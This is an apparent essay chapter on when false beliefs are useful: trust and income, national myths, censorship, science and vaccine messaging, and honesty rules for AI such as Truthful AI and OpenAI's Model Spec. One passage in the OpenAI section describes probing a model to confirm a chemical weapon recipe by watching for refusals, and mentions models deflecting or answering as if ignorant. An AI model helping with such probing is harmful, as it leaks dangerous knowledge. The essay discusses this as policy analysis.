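### The cost of trusting too much and too little

Beliefs about others affect the person who holds them as well as the group. In *The Right Amount of Trust*, Jeffrey Butler, Paola Giuliano and Luigi Guiso compared Europeans' incomes with their answers, on a scale from 0 to 10, when asked whether most people can be trusted. Incomes were highest among people who were fairly trusting but not completely so. Very suspicious people and the most trusting people both earned less, by an amount comparable to the income lost by not going to college.

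Their explanation is that suspicious people turn down good deals while trusting people get cheated. Suppose a deal earns you $30 if your partner is honest and loses you $100 if he is not. It is worth accepting only if at least 77% of partners are honest. If 85% are honest, a pessimist who thinks the figure is 70% will refuse and miss an average gain of $10.50 per deal. If only 70% are honest, an optimist who thinks the figure is 85% will accept and lose an average of $9 per deal.

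The survey cannot prove that trust affects income. People who earn well may trust others more easily, for instance, because they can afford to lose $100. But an effect of trust on income would also explain why incomes fall again at the top of the trust scale, which is harder to explain if income only affects trust.

The right amount of trust also depends on the place. Someone who moves from a village where everyone pays their debts to a city full of swindlers will be too trusting for a while, even if her belief was accurate at home. An AI system could help her by describing the city. It could help more by telling her how to check a particular landlord, because she would not have to choose between trusting everybody and trusting nobody.

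Correcting an optimist may help her but not the group. The $100 she loses usually goes to someone else, and her willingness to deal with strangers gives honest ones a chance they might not otherwise get. A town could benefit from people who trust slightly too much, but those people would be paying for the benefit, and many would stop if they knew. By contrast, correcting a pessimist helps both her and the honest people she has been avoiding.

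### Private answers and public announcements

In the example of the 100 people, everyone heard the report at once. An AI system usually tells one person at a time, and that person doesn't know who else has asked. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge only if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A mayor who reads out a figure at a crowded meeting comes close to creating common knowledge, but an AI system that gives the same figure in a thousand separate chats does not.

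In some cases, answering people privately only affects how quickly behaviour changes, because people react to what others already do and don't need to know what others have heard. Suppose that 45 of the 100 people contribute, and the 15 who wrongly expect at least half to do so ask an AI system one by one. The first learns that the figure is 45% and stops. The next learns that it is 44% and stops, and so on until only the 30 unconditional contributors are left. This slow decline leaves the town time to organise a pledge. If 55 people contributed at first, private answers would bring others in one at a time until 80 contributed.

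Private answers work much less well when people have to act together. The mayor could rescue the town with 45 contributors by announcing, "80 of you would contribute if you expected half to." But suppose a woman who is holding back hears this privately. Her neighbours' willingness depends on what they expect, and she has no reason to think they have heard the same thing, so she still expects 45 contributors and does nothing. Dozens of her neighbours could each hear it privately and do nothing for the same reason.

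In a town in Oaxaca, Mexico, Eric Arias tested the effects of a radio drama that discouraged violence against women. Some residents heard it in private, while others heard it where they knew their neighbours were listening too. Only the public broadcasts made people more likely to reject violence, which suggests that the drama worked by changing what people thought their neighbours would accept. Private chats with an AI may therefore be a poor way to end pluralistic ignorance, because a man can learn that most of his friends agree with him and still think they are unaware of this agreement.

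The same weakness makes private chats safer when the truth is alarming. A depositor who hears on the evening news that her bank could not pay everyone tomorrow has reason to expect a rush of withdrawals, because other depositors have heard it too. If she learns it in a private chat, she has no new reason to expect one.

This protection depends on people thinking of their chats as private, and they may stop doing so. Because so many people use the same few AI systems, a user can reasonably assume that her neighbours are getting much the same answers. A depositor who asks an AI about a rumour about her bank may guess that thousands of others are asking too. If the AI tells her that withdrawals have doubled since nine o'clock, she has good reason to withdraw her own money quickly.

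## National stories and trust in institutions

Deposit insurance would reassure that depositor only if she trusted the government to pay. People's willingness to pay taxes or accept a vaccine may also depend on thinking well of their country, its officials or its scientists. Some of these opinions are more favorable than the facts justify, and an AI system can tell people the facts. People have already learned similar facts through exhibitions, mobile phones and foreign newspapers, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

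### Pride and paying taxes

Miller defended national myths partly because he thought they make citizens willing to pay for one another. Some evidence suggests that national pride has this effect. In *National pride and tax compliance*, Macintyre, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed people one of three videos, let them earn money from a task, and then asked them to declare their income for tax. Australians who had seen symbols of Australian pride and identity were more honest. An earlier version, *National Pride and Tax Compliance* (2021), reported that non-Australians were less honest after such videos.

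National pride and trust are also correlated in surveys. Archbridge Institute's *Patriotism and Social Trust* (2022) found that national pride predicted Americans' trust in other people better than their age, income or education did. But pride may not be the cause, since people whose neighbours have always treated them well have reason both to trust others and to be proud of where they live.

People can feel proud at the sight of a familiar flag without believing anything false. Anyone defending national myths would also need to show that people who learn about their country's crimes lose the pride that makes them generous.

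### Learning about a country's crimes

The broadest test covered Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States, with more than 1,500 people in each country. Turkoglu, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Information alone might not be enough*, gave some participants facts about injustices their own group had committed, such as genocide, slavery or colonial crimes. The published version, *Facts as a foundation* (2026), reports that these participants acknowledged the injustice more and distanced themselves more from the national identity. The facts had no direct effect on denial or on willingness to take collective action.

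Of the effects in these experiments, the distancing is closest to the harm Miller feared. But someone can briefly feel less American and still pay taxes. An Italian experiment, *It's time* (2018), also suggests that people may be distancing themselves from the culprits more than from their compatriots. Participants read either a frank or an evasive account of Italian crimes in Ethiopia in 1935–36, which most of them had known little about. Those who read the frank account were more willing to accept that older generations were responsible, and to distance themselves morally from those generations. People who felt less pride and more shame were also more supportive of reparations, so a fall in pride may go with more generosity, at least towards the victims.

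Working with the facts may matter more than reading them. *Participating in a Digital-History Project Mobilizes People for Symbolic Justice* (Ditlmann, Firestone and Turkoglu, 2025) reports two experiments, with 552 students and 900 online workers, in which some people helped with an archive on Nazi persecution. Helping made people more supportive of symbolic justice and improved attitudes between groups.

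In *Fighting the Past*, Nyhan and Zeitzoff (2017) corrected a national story during a conflict. About 700,000 Palestinians fled or were expelled from their homes between 1947 and 1949, and some Jewish Israelis believe that Jewish forces played no important part in this. Many Palestinians left on their own or because their leaders told them to, but the Israeli historian Benny Morris concludes that in most places the decisive cause was an attack by Jewish forces or the fear of one.

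Jewish Israelis who read about the consensus among Israeli historians, including those on the right, became less likely to deny that Jewish forces played a part. They became somewhat more tolerant of protests, but their feelings towards Palestinians and their willingness to compromise for peace did not measurably change. Nyhan and Zeitzoff suggest that false beliefs about the past may be more a symptom of the conflict than a cause of it. If so, correcting a flattering story may have less effect, good or bad, than either reformers or defenders of myths expect.

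For decades after the Second World War, many Germans believed that the SS had committed the Nazis' crimes and that the regular army, the Wehrmacht, had fought honourably. Between 1995 and 1999, an exhibition toured the country with graphic evidence of the army's crimes. *Revisiting History, Reshaping Memory* compares survey data on more than 830,000 voters from before and after the exhibition reached different places. The exhibition provoked a political backlash, particularly among soldiers' children, but the backlash was local and soon faded. The way Germans talked about the Wehrmacht in public also changed.

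Soldiers' children had the most to lose, because the myth was also about their fathers. An AI system that corrects a national story will sometimes also be correcting a family story, and people will probably react worse when it does.

True history can also have useful effects that last far longer than the two months covered by the AI debunking experiments. In Lower Saxony, the history topics for the last two years of school varied by year group. Pupils who graduated in 2011 and 2012 studied communist East Germany, while those in the two years before and after studied Nazi Germany. Braghieri and Eichmeyer (2024), in *Learning from the Past*, surveyed more than 2,000 of them about twelve years later. Those who had studied East Germany still knew more about it, and their support for extreme left-wing ideas was 0.10 standard deviations lower, a small effect. However, the survey measured political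 views rather than national pride, and Germans are unlikely to have had a flattering view of either dictatorship already.

Elsewhere, pride has coexisted with years of argument about the past. YouGov's *Britain's young are becoming increasingly critical of the empire* reports that 33% of Britons think the British Empire is more a source of pride than shame, 21% think the opposite, and 39% think it is neither. The figures were much the same in 2019, before protesters threw a slave trader's statue into Bristol harbour. In a February 2026 survey of 5,306 Americans, most still embraced ideals such as free speech and equal opportunity, and 63% thought it very important that high school students learn how slavery and racial discrimination shaped the country (Washington Examiner's *Americans still embrace core founding principles despite differences* (2026)). Many Americans evidently see no conflict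 between embracing these ideals and teaching this history.

There is little evidence on the effect Miller cared about most. No published experiment seems to have shown people that a flattering national story was false and then measured whether they gave less to their compatriots. *Enslaving Memory* (Lipinski, 2025) registered a British experiment with about 1,600 adults that would at least measure pride, but the registry shows no results. One group was to read that Britain transported 3.1 million Africans, of whom 2.7 million arrived, and another that Britain was among the first nations to abolish the slave trade. Both statements are true, and both groups were also to read that Britain had been one of the dominant slave-trading countries. An AI system that gave either statement without the other would be paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

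### Confession and forgiveness in Sierra Leone

Airing painful truths about Sierra Leone's civil war made people there more cooperative. Much of the violence in the war, which lasted from 1991 to 2002, was between people from the same village. Years later, an organisation called Fambul Tok ("Family Talk") began holding two-day bonfire ceremonies where victims described what had happened to them and perpetrators asked for forgiveness. Nobody was prosecuted or paid for taking part.

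Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi (2015) tested the ceremonies in a randomised trial, described in *Can the Wounds of War be Healed?*, an earlier version of their 2016 article in *Science*. They randomly assigned 50 of 100 village clusters to hold a ceremony, with the other 50 as a comparison group, and surveyed people in 200 villages. The table gives the main results from *Community Reconciliation in Sierra Leone*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials.

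| Outcome | Villages with ceremonies compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Trust in former fighters | 22% higher |
| Strength of social networks | 11% higher |
| Taking part in parent-teacher associations | 32% higher |
| Signs of post-traumatic stress disorder | 11% of people, compared with 8% |
| Depression | 47% more common |
| Anxiety | 37% more common |

People in the villages that held ceremonies also forgave perpetrators more and gave more to public facilities such as health clinics. Both the benefits and the psychological harm lasted nearly three years. The 2015 version reported an increase of only 9% in trust in former fighters, so the size of that effect is uncertain. General trust in the community did not clearly change.

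Here the group benefited but individuals' mental health suffered, whereas defenders of noble lies expect the truth to free individuals from error and harm the group. About three more people in every hundred showed signs of post-traumatic stress disorder, and some of them may never have wanted to hear the stories again. Cilliers and colleagues conclude that social ties can recover without individuals healing psychologically, although supporters of truth commissions often assume that people heal as their community does.

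The trial is weaker evidence about flattering beliefs, because the villagers are unlikely to have had many illusions about the war. More than half had lost a family member to it. The change was that perpetrators admitted their crimes in front of everyone. Fambul Tok also set up communal farms and women's groups, which may have helped, although Cilliers and colleagues think the reconciliation itself explains most of the results.

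A chatbot cannot provide the parts of a ceremony that seem most likely to have rebuilt trust. A woman who asks a chatbot who burned her village in 1998 may relive the attack without hearing anyone apologise for it.

### Mobile internet and corrupt governments

Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, studied what happened when many people gained easy access to news their governments might not have chosen to give them. They combined surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries with data on the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough to make browsing the web on a phone practical. As 3G spread between 2008 and 2017, approval of governments fell on average.

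The fall occurred only where the government did not censor the internet. It was larger where the government censored newspapers and television, presumably because people there had more to learn. In the few countries with the least corruption, Guriev and colleagues found a rise instead, which suggests that people came to appreciate a clean government when they could compare it with others. The internet also helped people learn about particular scandals. After the Panama Papers (a huge leak of documents about offshore companies) and other corruption cases, people in areas with 3G came to see their governments as more corrupt.

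An institution deserves to lose trust only until people's opinion of it matches its conduct. Suppose a ministry awards 70% of its contracts honestly, but citizens think the figure is 95%. If a scandal lowers their estimate to 40%, the first 25 percentage points of the drop are deserved and the other 30 are not.

Much of the fall in approval looks deserved by this standard, because it followed real corruption and reversed where there was little corruption to find. But surveys of approval can't show whether it fell further than the corruption justified. In Europe, governing parties lost votes as mobile internet spread, and among opposition parties only the anti-establishment populists gained. Some voters may have concluded from one party's corruption that all the established parties were corrupt, much as fact-checks can make people doubt true statements too. They may also have believed false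 claims online.

Deserved distrust can still make people less cooperative. A shopkeeper who learns that ministers steal a third of the road budget has more reason to hide his sales from the tax office. Keeping him ignorant would protect tax revenue, but it would also protect the ministers. If he and enough other voters remove them, more of next year's budget will go on roads. An accurate AI system could limit the undeserved part of his loss of trust by telling him which officials took the money and how his country compares with its neighbours.

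### Uncensored news for students in Beijing

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave Chinese students access to the uncensored internet. The experiment ran from 2015 to 2017 and randomly assigned 1,400 university students in Beijing to get this access or carry on as before, according to a Stanford research brief, SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*

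Access alone did not lead students to look for politically sensitive news, so Chen and Yang paid some of them $2.50 per quiz to take quizzes that required a visit to the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. The American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) recounts that some read there about the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, which the Chinese press barely mentioned. The payments stopped after four months, but the students kept reading. Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, reports that by the end, 23% of those who had newly gained access were paying $4.50 a month themselves to keep it.

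The news changed what students knew, believed and planned to do. They became more sceptical of the government's performance and more pessimistic about economic growth. Lantern reports that they were also more likely to plan to study abroad and to say they had taken money out of the stock market. Averaged across all the measures, the typical student moved from the 47th to the 56th percentile, a noticeable but not enormous change.

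The government deserved to lose any trust it lost when these students learned that it had hidden major events. It is harder to say whether they became too pessimistic about the economy. A newspaper can print only true stories about China and still give too gloomy a picture, if its editors find bankruptcies more newsworthy than new railways. Even if every student judged correctly, the country could lose tax revenue if some decided to settle abroad after graduating.

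Students told each other little of what they learned. Chen and Yang conclude that censorship could survive even if many citizens gained access to uncensored news, because few would look for it and fewer would spread it. An AI system might inform people who aren't looking for such news. A student who asks about her grandfather's village in 1967, for example, could learn about the Cultural Revolution without opening a foreign newspaper. But a government that can block newspapers can do the same to a chatbot, or require its makers to leave out the Cultural Revolution.

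### An idealised picture of scientists

Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks openness can make the public less well informed. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), he notes that most people cannot check scientific claims themselves, so they have to decide whether to believe scientists by asking whether those scientists behave as good scientists should. But many people wrongly imagine that good scientists never let their values influence their work and follow the same strict method every time. When they see what scientists actually do, they may conclude that the scientists are frauds and reject true claims.

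John therefore denies that scientists have a general duty to be transparent. His argument holds even if the public reasons well. Someone who mistakenly believed that honest accountants never use estimates would be reasoning well if she fired her accountant for using one, but she would lose a good accountant.

His main example is the theft of thousands of emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia in 2009. In one email, a researcher described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". Many readers took this as a confession that temperatures were falling. The decline was in a set of tree-ring measurements, which had stopped matching thermometer readings after about 1960, and the trick was a way of drawing a graph without the mismatched measurements. Inquiries cleared the researchers of dishonesty, so most of the distrust was undeserved. But one inquiry fairly criticized the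 graph as misleading because it did not explain what they had done.

*Lying increases trust in science* (Hyde, 2025) starts from a similar puzzle. People say they want science to be transparent before they will trust it, yet some kinds of transparency make them trust it less. Byron Hyde, also a philosopher, thinks this is because disclosing good news about scientists raises trust in them, while disclosing bad news lowers it. If trust were all that mattered, scientists would do best to disclose only good news and to make it up when they had none.

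Hyde rejects this. *There Is a Cost to Being Honest About Science* calls the noble lie a "fake solution". Lies tend to come out, and they don't fix the real problem, which is that the public expects scientists to be better than anyone could be. One of his examples is a US law that has made drug companies' payments to doctors public since 2013. Trust in doctors then fell, which Hyde attributes to people thinking that good doctors never have such ties. Some of that fall may have been deserved, since patients have reason to care whether drug companies give their doctors money or gifts. But a patient who assumed that every payment was a bribe would be wrong about many good doctors.

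Hyde's remedy is to teach people how science really works, including that scientists make mistakes and have biases but can still do good work. By his own account, this should lower trust at first, because people would learn that scientists are less impartial than they thought. That one-time loss might be worth accepting if people who already expect scientists to disagree and make mistakes have less reason to be shocked by the next leaked email. But Hyde presents no trial of the remedy, and whole populations do not learn the philosophy of science quickly. John's argument would still apply to everyone who had not yet learned it.

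Leaving the idealised picture alone can also do harm, which John's argument tends to obscure. Trinity College Dublin's *Why do some people who trust in science also believe in scientific conspiracy theories?* points out that people often trust whatever looks scientific, such as charts, credentials and very precise numbers. In March 2025, two Italians, a radar researcher and a chemist with a theory about aliens harvesting human souls, announced that they had used satellite radar to find a hidden city up to two kilometres beneath an Egyptian pyramid. Someone who thinks that scientists with radar don't make mistakes has no reason to doubt this claim. The same article notes that people often take a scientist's hesitation as weakness rather than honesty, so a confident fraud can have an advantage over a careful researcher.

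The idealised picture may also be less common than it was. In *Political polarization of trust in science*, Hyde (2026) argues that trust and distrust in science have both grown, along political lines. He still blames poor understanding of how science works, because it lets people judge scientists by their politics. Where this has happened, concealing bad news would mainly reassure people who already trust scientists, and if the concealment were discovered, it would confirm what the others suspected.

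AI systems could carry out some of Hyde's remedy when people need it. In 2009 most readers saw the quotation about hiding the decline without the explanation about tree rings or the fair criticism of the graph. Someone who pasted the email into a chatbot could get both in a few seconds.

### Honest and reassuring vaccine messages

In experiments for *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues had more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read about a COVID-19 vaccine. Some read messages that openly described its good or bad features, and others read vague, reassuring ones.

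Openness about the vaccine's bad features made people less willing to have it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to have the vaccine, and it reduced trust and made them more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. Officials who want everyone vaccinated would be the most tempted to offer a soothing half-truth, but they would have gained nothing from it.

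This is compatible with Hyde, even though bad news increased trust. The bad news here was about a vaccine, and the authorities disclosed it against their own apparent interest, which is a sign of honesty. The emails and the drug company payments were bad news about the experts themselves, and hackers or a new law exposed it. An expert who wants to keep people's trust therefore has good reason to announce a problem before someone else does.

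The lower acceptance may have been reasonable, since people who learn that a vaccine works less well than they hoped should want it somewhat less. It would be a problem if they overreacted, for example by refusing a vaccine that was far safer than the disease. Honest messages might increase vaccination in the long run by building trust. If a message reduced acceptance by five percentage points this year but the extra trust raised it by more than that in the next campaign, public health would gain overall. The experiments could not test this because they measured people's intentions and attitudes and could not follow them into a later campaign.

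An authority that chooses to be vague also has to consider that AI systems may give people the details it left out. If a health ministry says only that a vaccine is "safe and effective", and a chatbot then tells a worried parent the rate of a rare heart problem, she may wonder why the ministry didn't. She would have found the number reassuring if the ministry had told her first.

### The advice on masks

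On 29 February 2020, the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" in preventing the general public from catching the coronavirus, but that everyone would be at risk if health workers could not get them. On 3 April, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised the public to wear cloth face coverings. That June, Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, said in an interview that officials had been worried about a shortage of masks for health workers. Critics have called the early advice a noble lie ever since.

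It was a lie only if the officials did not believe it, and there is evidence that at least some of them did. In early February, Fauci told a former health secretary in a private email that an ordinary drugstore mask would do little to keep out the virus, and advised her not to wear one on a trip. He had no reason to mislead her to save one mask. Officials also did not yet know how often people without symptoms spread the disease, and they later gave such spread as their main reason for changing the advice.

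But Adams claimed more than anyone knew. In most trials of masks against influenza, there had been too few participants, or they had worn masks too inconsistently, to show whether masks worked. This lack of good evidence for masks was not evidence that they failed. A large trial in Bangladesh later found that promoting masks in villages reduced symptomatic infections by about 9%. Adams also seemed to contradict himself by tweeting that masks did not protect the public but that health workers badly needed them. Both claims could be true, since health workers have training and spend hours close to infected patients, but Adams did not explain this. That March, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned in the *New York Times* that the message would damage trust.

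Fauci's public estimates of herd immunity are a clearer case of shading the truth. In December 2020, he told the same newspaper that he had raised his estimate of how many people would need to be immune partly because polls showed more Americans were willing to be vaccinated. He thought he could "nudge this up a bit". Nobody knew the right figure, so no number he gave was plainly false. But people who heard his estimates would have assumed they were based only on the science of the virus.

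Nobody knows how much either episode reduced trust, because so much else was dividing Americans at the time. It is also unclear whether an honest appeal would have saved as many masks for hospitals. Officials could have said that masks might help a little, but that nurses needed them much more and people should leave them on the shelf for now. Some people would still have bought masks, but many also bought them after being told that masks were useless.

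A chatbot that just repeated the official advice in March 2020 would have passed on the officials' overconfidence to everyone who asked. Saying that the evidence was poor would have been more accurate, and the chatbot could still have passed on the hospitals' request.

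## What honesty rules for AI should say about useful false beliefs

A chatbot that called the evidence on masks poor would have told people the truth without campaigning for or against masks. An AI system could treat useful false beliefs similarly, never deceiving anyone but having only a limited duty to volunteer, meaning a limited obligation to offer relevant truths that nobody has asked for. This is a compromise between protecting such beliefs and correcting as many as possible. The system would not correct a national myth in conversations where the myth did not matter, but it would not defend the myth if someone asked about it directly.

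### From lying to campaigning

An AI system can respond to a false belief in at least six ways. Suppose the woman with the sore knee asks a system to plan her shopping for the month, and her list includes glucosamine.

| Response | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Lying | Tells her that trials have proved the pills work |
| Paltering | Tells her only that a 2026 review found a significant reduction in pain |
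| Withholding | Changes the subject when she asks whether they work |
| Answering when asked | Puts them on the list, and sums up the evidence honestly if she asks |
| Volunteering | Puts them on the list and mentions once that they may help too little to notice |
| Campaigning | Raises the subject every month until she stops buying them |

The system pushes her harder towards the truth with each row. But a system that campaigns to change her mind can wear her down even if everything it says is true. Like a system that lies, it has decided what she ought to believe and is trying to make her believe it.

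The system can withhold information openly or covertly. If it says "I'd rather not advise on supplements," she can ask someone else. If it changes the subject, she may not notice that she never got an answer. Saying "I don't know whether they work" would be a lie if the system had the evidence.

A rule against deception forbids a system to lie, mislead with true statements, or hide that it is withholding something. A limited duty to volunteer information rules out repeatedly pressing the truth on someone in ordinary cases, though the system should certainly persist if the manufacturer had recalled the pills as poisonous. It is harder to decide whether the system should volunteer the truth or wait to be asked. One reasonable test is whether the truth would probably change a decision that matters to the person. The system can just put the pills on the list if she can easily afford them, but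 it should tell her how weak the evidence is if she has cancelled her physiotherapy to pay for them.

This test is easier to apply than asking whether a belief benefits society, because a system can often tell from the conversation what someone is deciding. Researchers haven't found out whether, for example, a country's founding story makes its taxpayers more honest, so a system can't know that either.

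### A standard for truthful AI

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) wrote that an AI system would ideally avoid misleading people with true statements, give informative answers and be open about the limits of its knowledge. They thought this ideal was too vague to enforce, so they proposed a narrower standard of truthfulness, under which a system must avoid stating falsehoods but can almost always stay silent.

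Inspectors could check a system against the narrow standard one statement at a time, without asking why it made the statement or how the listener understood it. However, the standard permits paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, and even a model told to argue truthfully could strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories. Evans and colleagues suggest that users could question the system further, for example by asking, "Would a trusted third-party judge your statement to be misleading?" If the answer is yes, a truthful system would have to say so or decline to answer, but this helps only people who think to ask.

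Evans and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, which depends on whether a statement matches the world, from honesty, which depends on whether it matches what the system believes. Suppose a company trained a system on textbooks that falsely say the country's founders kept every treaty, and rewarded it for repeating this. The system might come to believe the story, and telling it to a pupil would then be honest but not truthful. A truthfulness standard therefore prevents a company from evading the rules by first training its system to believe something false.

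No system can avoid every mistake, so the proposal bans only negligent falsehoods, which are statements the system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. An AI system that recommended limes for scurvy in 1870 might not have been negligent, but one that did so now would be. A statement that is 60% likely to be true could also break the rule if the system presented it as certain.

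Evans and colleagues give several reasons why this standard is stricter than the one the law usually sets for people. Many laws against falsehood require an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish in a machine. Concern for reputation may not restrain an AI system, and a company that used one to lie to a million people would not need employees who might expose it. High standards may also be easier to enforce for AI, because inspectors could record everything a system tells people, which would be intolerable if done to a person.

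Evans and colleagues accept that strict truthfulness has drawbacks. Companies would have to pay for it, and people might rely too heavily on systems that are nearly always right. If a system gives 1,000 answers, 10 of them wrong, and people act on a tenth of its answers without checking, they act on one wrong answer on average. If a strict standard cuts the errors to two but people act on 80% of the answers, they act on an average of 1.6 wrong ones. They also act on about 800 correct answers instead of about 100, so the standard is probably still worth having. Evans and colleagues recommend further safeguards where mistakes could be very harmful.

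Honesty rules for AI could prevent some falsehoods that do good. Fiction and simplified lessons for children work even if the audience knows they are not literally true, so a system can label them. Other falsehoods work only if they deceive someone, such as a lie that protects a whistleblower, a lie that stops a psychiatric patient from hurting someone, or a compliment on a bad haircut.

Evans and colleagues would often have the system refuse to comment instead. It has to refuse consistently, because if it praised good haircuts and declined to discuss bad ones, people would know what a refusal meant. The same problem would arise with national heroes. Suppose a history course covers 100 of them, 20 of whom did something shameful, and the system declines to discuss those 20 and five others. A pupil who gets a refusal can infer that there is an 80% chance the hero did something shameful. To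 protect the reputations of the 20, the system would have to refuse to discuss all 100, and pupils could not use it for their homework.

Evans and colleagues would also allow a few tightly controlled exceptions, such as undercover police work with a court order, as long as systems are truthful about the broad circumstances in which they might lie. This can work for the police because a suspect doesn't know when he is talking to an undercover system, but it would fail for national myths. If a system admitted that it might lie about the founders, nobody would have reason to believe its praise of them.

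### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, in August and October 2026. The August revision clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The latest version, dated 29 October, groups the rules under five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of these values, honesty and human agency, apply directly to false beliefs. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

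The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October text with the previous version and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), had a rule against lying that barred a model from making false statements and from deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. This duty is much wider than the one in *Truthful AI*, which almost always allows silence.

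The 2025 rule also covered white lies. In one of OpenAI's examples, a man has cheated on his girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive him. The model can sympathise and talk about how people rebuild trust, but it can't tell him it is sure she will.

But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes truthfulness as a default that only explicit instructions can override. Some of these instructions are harmless, as when a user asks for invented statistics for a satirical article. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can also give such instructions. In an example from the 2025 version of the Model Spec, a business tells its chatbot, Fred, to deflect questions about which model it runs on. OpenAI counts "I'm not sure" as a correct reply, although its usage policies may still forbid the business from misleading people.

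OpenAI's models could also deceive people to protect secrets, though this exception does not cover comforting beliefs. For example, someone might try to confirm a recipe for a chemical weapon by describing its steps and watching for a refusal. The model was supposed to answer as if it did not know. OpenAI ranked the possible responses from best to worst as a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie and revealing the secret. Refusing every chemistry question would also have protected the recipe, but it would have denied help to students studying chemistry.

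The 2025 version told models to correct factual mistakes gently and not to try to persuade users who hadn't asked for it. If a user insists that the Earth is flat, the model should say that scientists disagree, without arguing further. If a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind," the model can try to persuade them. If a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, the model should warmly say yes. OpenAI counts a reply that dwells on the country's unfinished struggle for equality as a violation, because it implies that there is a correct way to celebrate.

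None of this permits a model to protect a myth for society's sake. In its March post, OpenAI explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own. If models obeyed only the instructions they thought were good for society, OpenAI would end up settling moral questions for a great many people.

The October 2026 version applies similar reasoning to individuals. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it.

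### Four rules and four people

The table compares four simple rules an AI system could follow with four people who hold, or might form, a false belief.

| Person | Lie when it helps | Stay silent unless asked | Answer truthfully with care | Correct every error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient asks about a statin's side effects | "There aren't any" | Lists what people on the drug reported | Compares the drug with a dummy pill and describes the danger signs | Lists every effect ever reported, then corrects her ideas about diet |
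| A pupil asks whether George Washington cut down a cherry tree and owned up | "Yes" | "No" | Explains where the story came from and what he really did | Adds everything else the textbook got wrong |
| A taxpayer mentions that he has a 40% chance of an audit | Agrees | Ignores the figure | Gives the true figure if it affects a decision | Gives the true figure and works out how much he could gain by cheating |
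| A restaurant founder with poor odds asks for a menu design | "You can't fail" | Designs the menu | Designs it, and mentions the odds if she is about to risk her savings | Mentions the odds in every conversation |

Lying to the patient might spare her some nocebo symptoms, but she would not know which aches were signs of dangerous muscle breakdown. Also, if a system calls every symptom harmless, patients learn nothing from its reassurance, even when it is true.

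Staying silent unless asked does not work well for her either. She did ask a question, but not about people on a dummy pill, so a literal answer would leave out that information, as a typical leaflet does. A good answer has to include it.

The cherry tree story comes from Mason Weems, who put it in his biography of Washington in 1806, seven years after Washington died. Historians have found no evidence for it. A system that told a pupil the story was true would be lying, but a bare "no" could leave the pupil wrongly thinking that Washington was dishonest. The system could explain that Weems wanted to give children an example of honesty, and then offer a real reason to admire Washington, such as his giving up command of the army in 1783.

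The system doesn't need to mention slavery if the pupil asks only about the cherry tree story. If she wants help with an essay on Washington's life at Mount Vernon, leaving out the more than 300 enslaved people who lived there when he died would give a false picture of the place. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, doing so deliberately would count as lying by omission.

The taxpayer owes the same amount whatever his chance of an audit. Suppose his true risk is 12%, roughly what it was for the firms in Uruguay. If he only mentions in passing that he thinks it is 40%, a system with a limited duty to volunteer information could leave the mistake uncorrected. But suppose his accountant has offered him insurance that costs $250 and pays $1,000 towards the cost of handling an audit. The insurance would be worth $400 on average at a 40% risk, but it is worth only $120 at 12%. The system should then tell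 him the true figure, because the mistake is about to cost him money.

OpenAI's advice to correct mistakes gently would favour a brief correction in both situations. The experiments in Uruguay and Bulgaria suggest that this would do little harm to tax revenue in some countries but might do more in others. Even where it might do more harm, a system should not confirm the 40% figure, and it should give the true risk to anyone who asks. It can add that the tax is due either way.

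For the founder, the right answer depends on how much she could lose and whether she can still change her mind. Suppose she will lose $100,000 if her restaurant fails and gain $60,000 if it succeeds. She puts her chance of success at 80%, which would give her an average gain of $28,000, but if her real chance is 50%, she faces an average loss of $20,000. Her confidence may make her work harder, but it would have to raise her chance to about 63% for her to break even. The system should tell her this before she signs the lease, even though she asked only about the menu.

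If success would bring her $150,000, the restaurant would be a good bet even with a 50% chance of success, and the system would have less reason to interrupt. Once she has signed the lease and spent the money, regular reminders of her poor chances would mostly discourage her. She would still need an honest answer if she asked whether to borrow more.

The rule of answering truthfully with care does best in all four cases, partly because "with care" leaves so much to judgement. If two companies adopted it, one company's system might warn the founder while the other's might only design her menu. A published version of the rule would need to include examples like these so that people know what to expect.

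### Silence, secrecy and scale

Critics of a limited duty to volunteer information can object that leaving it out is also a policy choice when a system has a billion users. If ten million pupils ask for help with essays about Washington and the system mentions slavery only to those who ask, its developer has influenced what a generation learns, much as a textbook publisher would. OpenAI accepted part of this objection in 2025, when it told models never to avoid a topic just because it is controversial, since refusing "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". One of its examples of a bad answer describes Tiananmen Square as a historic gathering place and leaves out the 1989 massacre.

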